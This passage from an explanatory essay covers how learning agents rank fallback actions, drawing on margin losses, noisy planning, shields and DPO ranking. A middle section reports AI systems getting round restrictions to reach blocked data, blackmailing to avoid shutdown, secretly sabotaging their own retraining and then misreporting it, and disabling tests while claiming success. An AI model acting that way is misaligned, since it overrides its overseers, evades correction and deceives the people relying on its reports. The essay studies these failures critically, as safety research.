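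penalty = max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated action).

The margin is zero for the demonstrated action and positive for the others. Suppose the margin for the others is 1, the demonstrated action has a value of 5, and two other actions have values of 4.5 and 2. The penalty is 4.5 + 1 − 5 = 0.5, and training reduces it by widening the gap between the top two values. The action valued at 2 is already more than 1 below the demonstrated action, so it does not add to the penalty. The penalty therefore constrains the value of every untried action relative to the demonstrated one, but not the order of the untried actions among themselves.

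Over the first million steps, the resulting agent outscored a strong version of DQN in 41 of 42 Atari games. The DQN agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because the DQN agent trained without demonstrations.

*Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues, 2018) used a margin to train a network for a robot that pushes a box to a target without disturbing the boxes around it. The network learned from the plans of a slow but reliable planner. It also assigned values to moves the planner had not chosen, and those values could be arbitrary. Whenever an unchosen move scored at least as high as the chosen one, training lowered its value as if it were four steps further from the goal than the chosen one. If each step subtracts 1 point, a chosen move ten steps from the goal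 is worth −10, and the unchosen move is lowered to −14.

The robot then used these values to look ahead. It simulated several short sequences of moves, sampling each move with a softmax over the values, and added the network's estimate for the final situation. It carried out the first move of the best sequence and planned again. The values of lower-ranked moves therefore influenced which moves it examined. The table gives success rates on 500 random tasks, with and without large errors in the simulated physics.

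| | Accurate physics | Large physics errors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow planner, plan carried out without checking | 98.0% | 15.7% |
| Highest-valued move, no lookahead | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Lookahead, six sequences of six moves | 88.0% | 82.8% |
| Same lookahead, after further reinforcement learning | 94.4% | 90.1% |

Looking ahead made up for much of the weakness in the learned values, and replanning after every move protected the robot from errors in its physics model. Bejjani and colleagues did not test the network without the margin, so the margin's own contribution is unknown. The figure of four steps also depends on their observation that a bad push can usually be undone. A push that knocks a glass off the table would get the same −14 as one that nudges a box the wrong way.

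### Planning as if the agent will slip

A planner can also go wrong because its model of the environment is wrong. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn a model from limited data and then search it for the best plan, which often depends on the model's mistakes. Their remedy was to plan as though the agent will take a random action with probability ε at each step. This makes a plan that exploits a flaw through 20 exact moves look much less attractive, because with ε = 0.1 and many possible actions, the agent would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time.

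They prove that the loss in the real environment is at most the sum of two amounts:

- the value that the best noisy policy gives up compared with the best policy of any kind;
- twice the largest error that the model makes about the value of any policy the planner may consider.

More noise raises the first amount and tends to lower the second. In randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions, a moderate ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the agent got more data for its model.

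A noisy planner has to consider what happens after its second-best and worst actions, so, like Sarsa, it prefers situations in which a slip does little damage. This protects it only from dangers that its model contains, so a planner whose model leaves out a cliff will never simulate slipping off it.

### Feeding search results back into the values

An agent that plans by search can keep overrating the actions its search rejects. Suppose the agent's network rates action A highest, but a search shows that A leads to a bad result and selects B. The agent takes B and learns from what follows. Because the agent never takes A, its network goes on rating A highest.

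Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) fixed this in *Combining Q-learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* with a method called SAVE. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a simulator and returns more often to the promising ones. SAVE starts the search from the network's values, stores the revised value of every action, and trains the network on those as well as on real experience. The extra training term applies a softmax to the network's values and the search's values, then penalizes the difference between the resulting probabilities.

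Suppose the network gives three actions values of 6, 5 and 1, and the search revises them to 2, 5 and 1. The softmax turns the network's values into probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and the search's values into 5%, 94% and 2%. Training moves the network toward the search's probabilities, which lowers the probability of the first action even though the agent never took it.

Hamrick and colleagues tested SAVE on three tasks in which an agent stacks blocks, with up to tens of thousands of possible actions at each step. Without the extra term, performance fell sharply when they turned off the search at test time, which suggests that the underlying values were poor. On two of the tasks, searching more than in training could make results worse, because the search used the same poor values to evaluate the situations where it stopped. The full method did much better on all three.

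They also built a test called Tightrope, a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. In the hardest settings, 95% of the actions ended the attempt, so a random agent would cross the whole chain about once in ten trillion tries. A competing method, based on the game-playing program AlphaZero, learned from how often the search visited each action. With a small search budget, most visits went to bad actions, so this method learned to repeat them. SAVE was much more reliable because it recorded that those actions were bad.

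SAVE constrains the relative values of all the actions, but some more tightly than others. When Hamrick and colleagues penalized errors in the raw values instead of the softmax probabilities, performance dropped. They suggest that the softmax lets the network be imprecise about poor actions and concentrate on telling good ones apart. That trade is sensible for performance, but a safety engineer might also care whether a poor action is merely useless or catastrophic, and the softmax gives almost no weight to that difference. All these experiments used a perfect simulator.

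### When the world model is wrong

Most agents outside games have to learn their simulator, or world model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, in principle, very little error in this model is harmless. A world model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if planning with it reverses the true order of two of them, as a hackable reward does.

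The impossibility result also has the same form as the one for rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order, it assigns them all the same value, or their true values are all equal. This holds even if the set includes only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the true value and lowers the value under the model, the two values give opposite rankings of the policies reached by a small step in that direction and a small step the opposite way. If no policy in the set allows such a change, the two values rise and fall together, and the paper proves that they then rank all policies in the same order.

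On almost any finite set of policies, some simpler reward is safe to optimize, but world models have no such guarantee. The paper gives a task with two states and three deterministic policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one earns it in only one of the states. These policies have the same order under every possible world model, so there is no safe model whose ordering differs from the true one. The example shows that the proof for rewards doesn't carry over to world models. It doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous, because exploitation can't occur in it either. The paper leaves open when a safe model exists.

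A weaker guarantee is available to a designer who tolerates small reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ is the model's largest error about the probability of any set of next states, and ε is the tolerance. No two policies can differ by more than ε in one direction in reality and by more than ε in the other under the model, as long as the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

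With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model 100 times as accurate.

The guarantee is much weaker when one outcome is catastrophic. If rewards run from −1,000 to 1 and the designer still tolerates a reversal of only 1 point, rescaling the rewards makes ε about 0.001, and the horizon for the same model drops from 11 steps to 1.09. The formula describes the worst case, so a real model may be safe for longer, but the designer can't rely on that without knowing where the model makes errors.

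### Language models that plan

Language-model agents now plan in a similar way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a design in which a language model proposes actions and predicts their results, and a tree search decides which branches to explore. On block-stacking puzzles, the search let a model with 33 billion parameters beat GPT-4, which reasoned step by step without search.

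*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models misjudge the effects of actions that nobody took, though fine-tuned models are much more accurate when given the other actors' actions. In the board game Diplomacy, an agent used a language model to predict the board after each of several candidate moves. The agent gained more from considering more candidates when all players' moves were known, but gained almost nothing otherwise.

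Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that language models predict the next screen of a computer task well but rapidly get worse at planning a whole procedure. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that agents choose much better when they see the true result of each action, but that simulating results with a prompted language model can be worse than not simulating at all. It also reports that a world model's total error is a poor guide to how well an agent plans with it, because errors about the facts that decide between actions matter much more than other errors.

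*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of an agent drifting toward its simulator's mistakes. The researchers trained a shopping agent inside a language model that imitated a web store and judged whether each purchase met the customer's requirements. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real test store. After 30 training updates, 37 of 1,024 attempts were false successes, meaning they succeeded in the simulator but failed in the store. After 75 updates, there were 131. False failures stayed between 8 and 12. Some of the increase may have occurred because the simulator judged more purchases successful, but random errors alone would not favor the agent so heavily.

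After 150 updates, the agent succeeded on 56.5% of 200 test tasks, compared with 63.5% for one trained in the real store. Starting in the store and then mixing the two sources gave 68.5%. In a separate comparison, correcting only the false successes in a random half of the task groups raised the success rate from 45.0% to 60.5%, while correcting only the false failures raised it to 52.5%. With 200 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance. In replays from a household game, false failures were more common, so the direction of the bias depends on the environment.

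Mao and colleagues also show why ranking attempts in the right order isn't enough for training that compares each attempt with the average of its group. If three attempts earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, the middle one is above the average of 0.6, so training encourages it. If a simulator scores them 0, 0.2 and 1, the order is the same, but the middle attempt is below the average of 0.4, so training discourages it.

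The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that search will systematically exploit any loophole in a simulator. It recommends planning in short segments and checking each against real feedback, much as the box-pushing robot did. But shorter plans don't help if the scorer is at fault. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) traces the failures of larger searches to scorers that discard all the valid lines of reasoning the search has found.

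### From wrong predictions to wrong values

All these agents had roughly the right goal, such as avoiding a fall off the cliff or making a purchase that met the customer's requirements. They misjudged what their actions would lead to, which is an error of competence. Much of the concern in alignment is about an agent that predicts the results correctly but prefers the wrong ones.

Taking a maximum creates a bias whether the errors are in the world model or the reward model. The lower bound of van Hasselt and colleagues holds for errors from any source, so an agent that follows a flawed reward model will also favor whatever that model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong world model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward reverses the same two. This connects the two kinds of error only weakly, since a suitably chosen reward can reverse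 almost any pair. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, and the agent's policy ignores the situation, a wrong world model does no harm but a wrong reward still can.

Correction through experience works much less well when the reward itself is wrong. An agent that overestimates an action's reward receives less than it predicted when it tries the action, so it lowers its estimate. An agent that accurately predicts a wrong reward receives what it predicted, so further experience confirms the mistake. Double DQN and SAVE have the same limitation, because they improve the agent's estimates of whatever reward the developer supplied. If that reward favored deceiving users, SAVE would help the network learn more efficiently to value deception.

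Margins are easier to transfer because they require only an example of an acceptable action, not correct scores for the others. But a single margin puts a harmless mistake and a disaster the same distance below the demonstrated action. Hester and colleagues' formula allows a different margin for each action, so a developer could push dangerous actions further down. Someone would first have to identify those actions, including ones no demonstrator ever took.

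## What agents do when their preferred action is blocked

Developers who can't train an agent to avoid every dangerous action can have a separate program check each action before the agent takes it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call this program a shield and build it from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. The shield blocks any action that, according to the model, could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety.

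In one example of shielding, an agent controls the valve of a 100-liter water tank that must not overflow. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 liters flow in each second. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because another 6 liters could flow in before the valve can close.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards. For shields that check afterwards, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single action. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list. If every listed action is unsafe, it picks a safe action that isn't on the list.

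### How a lower preference becomes behavior

Suppose two delivery robots can each drive straight to a door, wait, or cut across a flower bed. The shield blocks only collisions with people.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted ranking | straight, wait, flower bed | straight, flower bed, wait |
| Path clear | drives straight | drives straight |
| Person on the path | waits | crosses the flower bed |
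| People on the path and in the flower bed | waits | waits |
| Person on the path, shield also protects the flowers | waits | waits |

The robots behave identically on a clear path, so a test without pedestrians won't reveal the difference between them. If one person stands in the way on 5% of trips, Robot B drives over the flowers on those trips, because that is its second preference. If someone is also in the flower bed, it acts on its third.

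The last row shows that a more complete shield makes Robot B's poor ranking harmless. The order of lower-ranked actions matters only among those the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues design their shields to interfere as little as possible, so the agent's ranking determines any choice the safety rules don't cover.

### What agents learn behind a shield

When a shield replaces a blocked action, the agent sees the reward for the substitute but not what the blocked action would have led to. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the blocked action or crediting it with the reward the substitute earned. Under the second method, if the shield replaces driving at a pedestrian with waiting, and waiting earns 2 points, the agent learns that both actions are worth 2, because both have the same result behind the shield. The researchers warn that with either method the shield has to stay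 on after training, since even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested how agents behave after removing a shield that blocks risky actions. They used deep Q-learning to train agents for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield calculated each action's risk of leading to a collision within the next few steps and blocked actions above a threshold, which was 1% for a strict shield and 50% for a lenient one. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 points for every action the shield blocked, even though they never carried it out.

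The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training, with the strict shield and with no shield. The agents' rewards encouraged them to take risks to cut off their opponent.

| Training | Wins with a shield | Wins without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, feedback | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient shield, feedback | 925 | 741 |

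With the shield on, the four agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. With it removed, the agent that had trained without a shield had 43 fewer wins, while the agent that had trained behind a shield without feedback had 208 fewer.

Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because a player can also lose when the opponent finishes its apples first. But Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions in unshielded games at regular points during training, and the pattern was similar. Agents that got no feedback about blocked actions failed to learn the safety constraint. They had never received a negative reward for those actions, so they could rate them as highly as safe ones.

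Feedback helped, especially with the strict shield, but agents trained without a shield were still the safest when no shield was present. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were harder to learn from than real crashes, because a blocked action might have caused a collision only several steps later.

The four agents were nearly indistinguishable until the shield was removed, so the experiment is a reason not to treat good behavior behind a shield as evidence of a good ranking. It isn't a reason to train without shields, because the unshielded agents learned by crashing, which is harmless in Snake but would be unacceptable for a robot working near people.

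### A shield that changes during training

Shields usually require a model of the environment's risks, which developers may not have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) describes a system that estimates those risks as the agent explores and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally allows an action if the agent could take it and still keep the estimated risk of a safety violation over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. When the shield rules out the agent's first choice, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest estimated value, so the value ranking again determines the fallback.

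The agent also gets more direct feedback than a penalty. On 5% of training steps, it picks at random from all the actions, including those the shield would block, and experiences the result. This gives it evidence about blocked actions but makes training somewhat dangerous.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of disaster. In the gravity task, it must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in.

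| | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The unshielded agents lost points for safety violations, but their other rewards outweighed the penalty. Shielding prevented most of the harm but also reduced the reward substantially. In the gravity environment, agents with a shield calculated from the true risks earned a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, so imperfect risk estimates caused much of the lost reward.

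The protection depended on how many steps ahead the shield checked. In crossroads, agents with a 75-step shield took the dangerous road, as unshielded agents did, while those with a 100-step shield took the safe one. The agents' rewards were the same in both cases, so when the danger was too far ahead for the shield to detect, they followed their preference for the risky road.

Changing the shield also disrupted agents that had adapted to the old one. In three of the five tasks, rewards fell after the shield's first update and recovered as the agents learned to act within the new limits. An agent may have learned little about its fallback actions if it rarely needed them before.

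### Claude's workarounds on real websites

Language-model agents also run into blocks, though a web page or tool that refuses a request seldom offers a list of safe alternatives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case involving its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
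- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

The last two are workarounds. Claude could have stopped and reported that it couldn't get the data, but it found another way to get the same result. The link-shortening cases resemble the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because blocking one way of fetching pages left a close substitute available.

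Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, which limits what the models can do without changing what they would do if they had access again.

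### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

In the 2025 Agentic Misalignment experiments, researchers placed models in simulated companies and deliberately closed off the acceptable routes to a goal. In one scenario, a model read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and others revealing an executive's affair. It could try to prevent the shutdown by threatening to expose the executive. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of tests, and that other companies' models behaved similarly.

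Newer models do much better on these scenarios. Anthropic claims to have fully removed the behavior from newer models (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, more cautiously describes substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

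They also looked for failures in new fictional scenarios. In one, an AI company plans to remove a model's internal representations related to introspection. The agent working on the project finds records of its own earlier objections. The team has overruled them and restricted the agent's posting rights, and the training run is already queued.

In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that canceling the run would alert the team, who would probably restart it. The model instead replaced a data file with zeros so that the run would have no effect, then reported that the run had completed normally. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

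Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. These are the results for five of them.

| | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorized intervention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Models that intervened openly, for example by pausing the run, told the team what they had done. This fallback overrides the people in charge but at least lets them reverse the decision.

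Gemini committed secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74% for its rate. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one against only some of the models.

### Bad ranking, missed restriction or artificial menu

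An agent that takes a forbidden workaround when its preferred action is blocked may rank the workaround above stopping, or it may not recognize that the workaround is forbidden. The test may also have offered such unnatural options that the result is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time. If the behavior stops when they state the restriction plainly, the agent had probably missed it. If it stops when they add a realistic, acceptable option, the lack of one probably caused the behavior. If it continues after both changes, a bad ranking is the most likely explanation.

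#### Did the agent recognize the restriction?

Whether a model recognizes wrongdoing can vary between runs of the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 help the fictional founder of a failing startup. In one run, the model read company records showing a $35,000 transfer to the founder. At the founder's request, it removed the transfer from a file, and it also left it out of a reply to an investor. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run, it noticed that the founder's figures would mislead investors and refused to send them.

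*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them and of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them without telling the user.

Anthropic came closest to changing one feature at a time when it investigated incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This makes simple confusion about the setting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model may still have thought it was probably in a simulation.

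Written reasoning also may not reflect what caused an action. Even if it does, a rate of 2% across sessions could mean that the agents rank misbehavior first in a few situations or that they occasionally sample it in many.

#### How artificial was the menu?

The 96% figure applies to situations that researchers built to leave the model no good option. If one deployment in 100,000 reached such a situation, a 96% rate would cause harm in slightly fewer than one in 100,000. The experiments revealed a dangerous fallback, but they didn't measure how often deployed models would run out of good options.

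Models may also behave differently in tests because they are guessing what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective substantially changed its success rate, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A high failure rate in a staged scenario may therefore overstate the rate in real use.

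The sabotage scenario is less restrictive than the 2025 ones, because the agent could refuse to take part and tell the team why. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the suspicion affected how often it did so.

The coding sessions came from real users, so an artificial menu can't explain what happened in them. One agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the tests. It could have reported the failure. A bad ranking or a lapse in recognition better explains cases like this.

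### Failing before working around the rules

Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 proposes that a model whose preferred action is blocked should fail the task rather than work around the rules. This is a version of the earlier condition that doing nothing should rank above every unacceptable option.

The norm works only if the model can tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary obstacle. Finding a document elsewhere is usually good work when a link is dead, but getting around a demand for payment is not. If a tool returns only an error message, the agent may be unable to tell which kind of block it has met. Developers could help by indicating in the tool's output whether a limit is deliberate.

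Training also has to make failing worthwhile. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, an honest report of failure earns 0, and a workaround earns 1 if the graders miss it and −1 if they catch it. If they catch a share d of workarounds, the average reward for one is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d.

Training then favors workarounds unless the graders catch more than half of them. If an honest report of failure earns 0.4 points, the graders need to catch only 30% of workarounds to make reporting failure equally rewarding. But if reporting failure earns too much, the agent may give up on tasks it could have completed.

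When a blocked agent stops, reporting the failure matters as much as the decision to stop. A coding agent that gives up on a test and claims success has avoided one forbidden action by taking another. Stopping can also cause damage, as when an agent halts halfway through moving a customer's records. An agent in that position would need a ranking of the ways it could fail.

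## Whether preference training teaches models a ranking

An agent whose first choice is blocked falls back on a good option only if its training taught it to rank one second. Preference training may not teach this ranking, although it seems suited to the task because its data consist of comparisons between better and worse responses. Even when the training works perfectly, it doesn't guarantee that a model becomes more likely to give the better response in each pair.

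### What perfect training would produce

The usual training objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Write r(y) for the reward of response y and p_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. The best possible policy, already familiar from the case for tail limits, is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective for any policy p leaves

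β log Z − β × KL divergence of p from p*.

The policy can't change β log Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the best policy.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z. Response a ends up more likely than response b only if

r(a) − r(b) > β × log(p_ref(b)/p_ref(a)).

If the reference model gives *b* 100 times the probability of *a*, the trained model will make *a* more likely than *b* only if the reward gap exceeds 0.46 when β is 0.1, or 4.6 when β is 1. A smaller gap raises the probability of *a* but leaves it below that of *b*.

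Suppose a refusal, a vague reply and a harmful reply earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model ranks them in the opposite order.

| | Refusal | Vague reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Perfect training, β = 2 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Perfect training, β = 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Perfect training, β = 0.5 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

At β = 2, the harmful reply is still the most likely, even though the rewards are correct and the training is perfect. At β = 1, it comes last, but the vague reply is still more likely than the refusal. The full order is correct only when β is below 0.91, which is the reward gap between the refusal and the vague reply (1) divided by log 3. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a condition of the same form for lists of any length. Theořder is correct if β is no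 larger than the smallest such ratio among pairs of neighboring responses that the reference model has in the wrong order.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same ideal policy but uses the formula in reverse, reading a reward off the policy. Define a response's *relative score* as

score(y) = β × log(p(y)/p_ref(y)).

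For the ideal policy, this equals the reward apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers response w to response l with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the reward of w minus that of l. The constant cancels in this difference, so DPO can replace m with the difference in relative scores and train on

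loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every relative score is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

A response's relative score measures how much training has changed its probability, not how likely it is now. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1. Training raises the preferred response to 0.01 and leaves the other unchanged. The preferred response now has the higher relative score, but the model is still ten times as likely to give the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO's implicit preference decisions as showing whether training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model.

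### How well tuned models rank responses

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

They also calculated what perfect training would achieve from each reference model. If a share q of judges prefers w to l, the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds of w against l by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). With q = 75% and β = 0.1, this factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so perfect training could correct a very large error. The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several judgments per pair. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β values.

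| | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy adjusted for length | Ideal adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Guessing would score 50%. The unadjusted figures are lower partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect and raises the scores to just above chance. But models don't sample from length-adjusted probabilities, so the ranking that the adjusted figures measure doesn't directly affect what users see.

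The low scores are less worrying for safety than they look, because each pair compares two specific texts rather than two kinds of reply. A model could rank half of these pairs wrongly and still refuse nearly every dangerous request, using different wording from the refusals in the pairs. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, while the model was close to its starting point, a judge preferred its responses more often as ranking accuracy rose. Further from that point, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the judge preferred the model's responses less often.

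### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong order

To put a pair in the right order, DPO has to do more than favor the preferred response. It has to overcome the reference model's initial preference for the other one. Let c = log(p_ref(l)/p_ref(w)). Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on it is at most

log(1 + e^(−βc)).

With β = 0.1, correcting a hundredfold error in the reference model requires the loss to fall from 0.69 to 0.49, which is easy enough. Correction is much harder for long responses because small errors accumulate over many tokens. If two replies have 200 tokens each, and the reference model makes each token of the rejected reply 28% more likely, on average, than each token of the preferred one, then c is about 50. The loss then has to fall to 0.0067, about 1% of its starting value.

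Meanwhile, the training signal weakens as the difference m grows. Its strength is 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when m reaches 5, the point at which this pair would change order. DPO therefore almost stops adjusting the pair while the rejected reply is still the more likely one.

Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained three older models, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, on comparisons that Anthropic collected. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had mostly widened the margin in pairs already in the right order, and had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs, by the time the model performed best on held-out data. These experiments used a single dataset, but the theorem applies to any pair.

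DPO can also damage a correct order when the model is too simple to satisfy every comparison. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses and a single adjustable parameter, so that raising one response's probability lowers another's. When some pairs were compared more often than others, DPO reversed part of the correct order and lowered the average reward. The average reward rose when each pair was compared ten times.

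DPO can still teach a model a first choice. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that after DPO, 50 models picked a designated word 88% of the time on average, up from 27%. The test measures only whether a model picks that word, so a model could pass it while ranking the remaining words in any order.

### Losses that use a whole list

A natural alternative is to train on rankings of several responses instead of pairs. The standard method is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the responses still available. The loss is the negative log probability of the observed ranking, which is the same as DPO's loss when there are only two responses.

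A developer can train a model on the top choice alone or on the full ranking. Suppose the model gives three responses relative scores of 2, 1 and 0, in the right order. The probability of picking the best response is e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.67, so training on the top choice alone gives a loss of 0.41. Training on the full ranking adds a loss of 0.31 for picking the better of the remaining two, which has a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73.

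| Scores of the best, middle and worst responses | Top-choice loss | Full-ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.41 | 1.72 |

Swapping the lower two scores doesn't change the top-choice loss, which implements the choice-only view, but the full-ranking loss penalizes the swap heavily.

The top-choice loss still pushes down the score of each lower response, in proportion to that response's current share of the probability on the list, here 24% and 9%. If the scores can move independently, this narrows any gap between the losing responses. Since every relative score starts at 0, the losing responses' scores fall by the same amount, and the odds between those responses stay as they were in the reference model. An agent trained this way would rank its fallbacks in the order the model learned before alignment.

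Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this loss in *STAIF* to train models to follow complicated instructions. They compare one response that meets every subjective requirement with several that omit or violate some of them, and leave the failures unranked. This makes sense if the developer cares only about whether the model follows the instruction fully, but it doesn't train the model to prefer a near miss to a complete failure.

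Researchers have proposed several ways to use more of the list. LiPO, one of the earlier listwise methods, compares responses in pairs. It weights each pair by that pair's contribution to a chosen ranking metric (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). Common metrics discount lower positions, so a mistake between the top two responses would count for more than one between the bottom two.

In *Beyond Pairwise*, presented at ICLR 2026, Tang and Feng (2025) replace Plackett–Luce with other models of how judges choose. They prefer a Mallows model, which uses only the order of the responses. A judge's chance of picking a response falls by a constant factor for each better response available. If the factor is one-half, the judge picks the best of three responses 57% of the time, the middle one 29% and the worst 14%, however close they are in quality. Tang and Feng expect this to make training less sensitive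 to noisy judgments.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, protect against wrong rankings more directly. They mix the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

(1 − ρ) × loss for the observed ranking + ρ × loss for the worst ranking.

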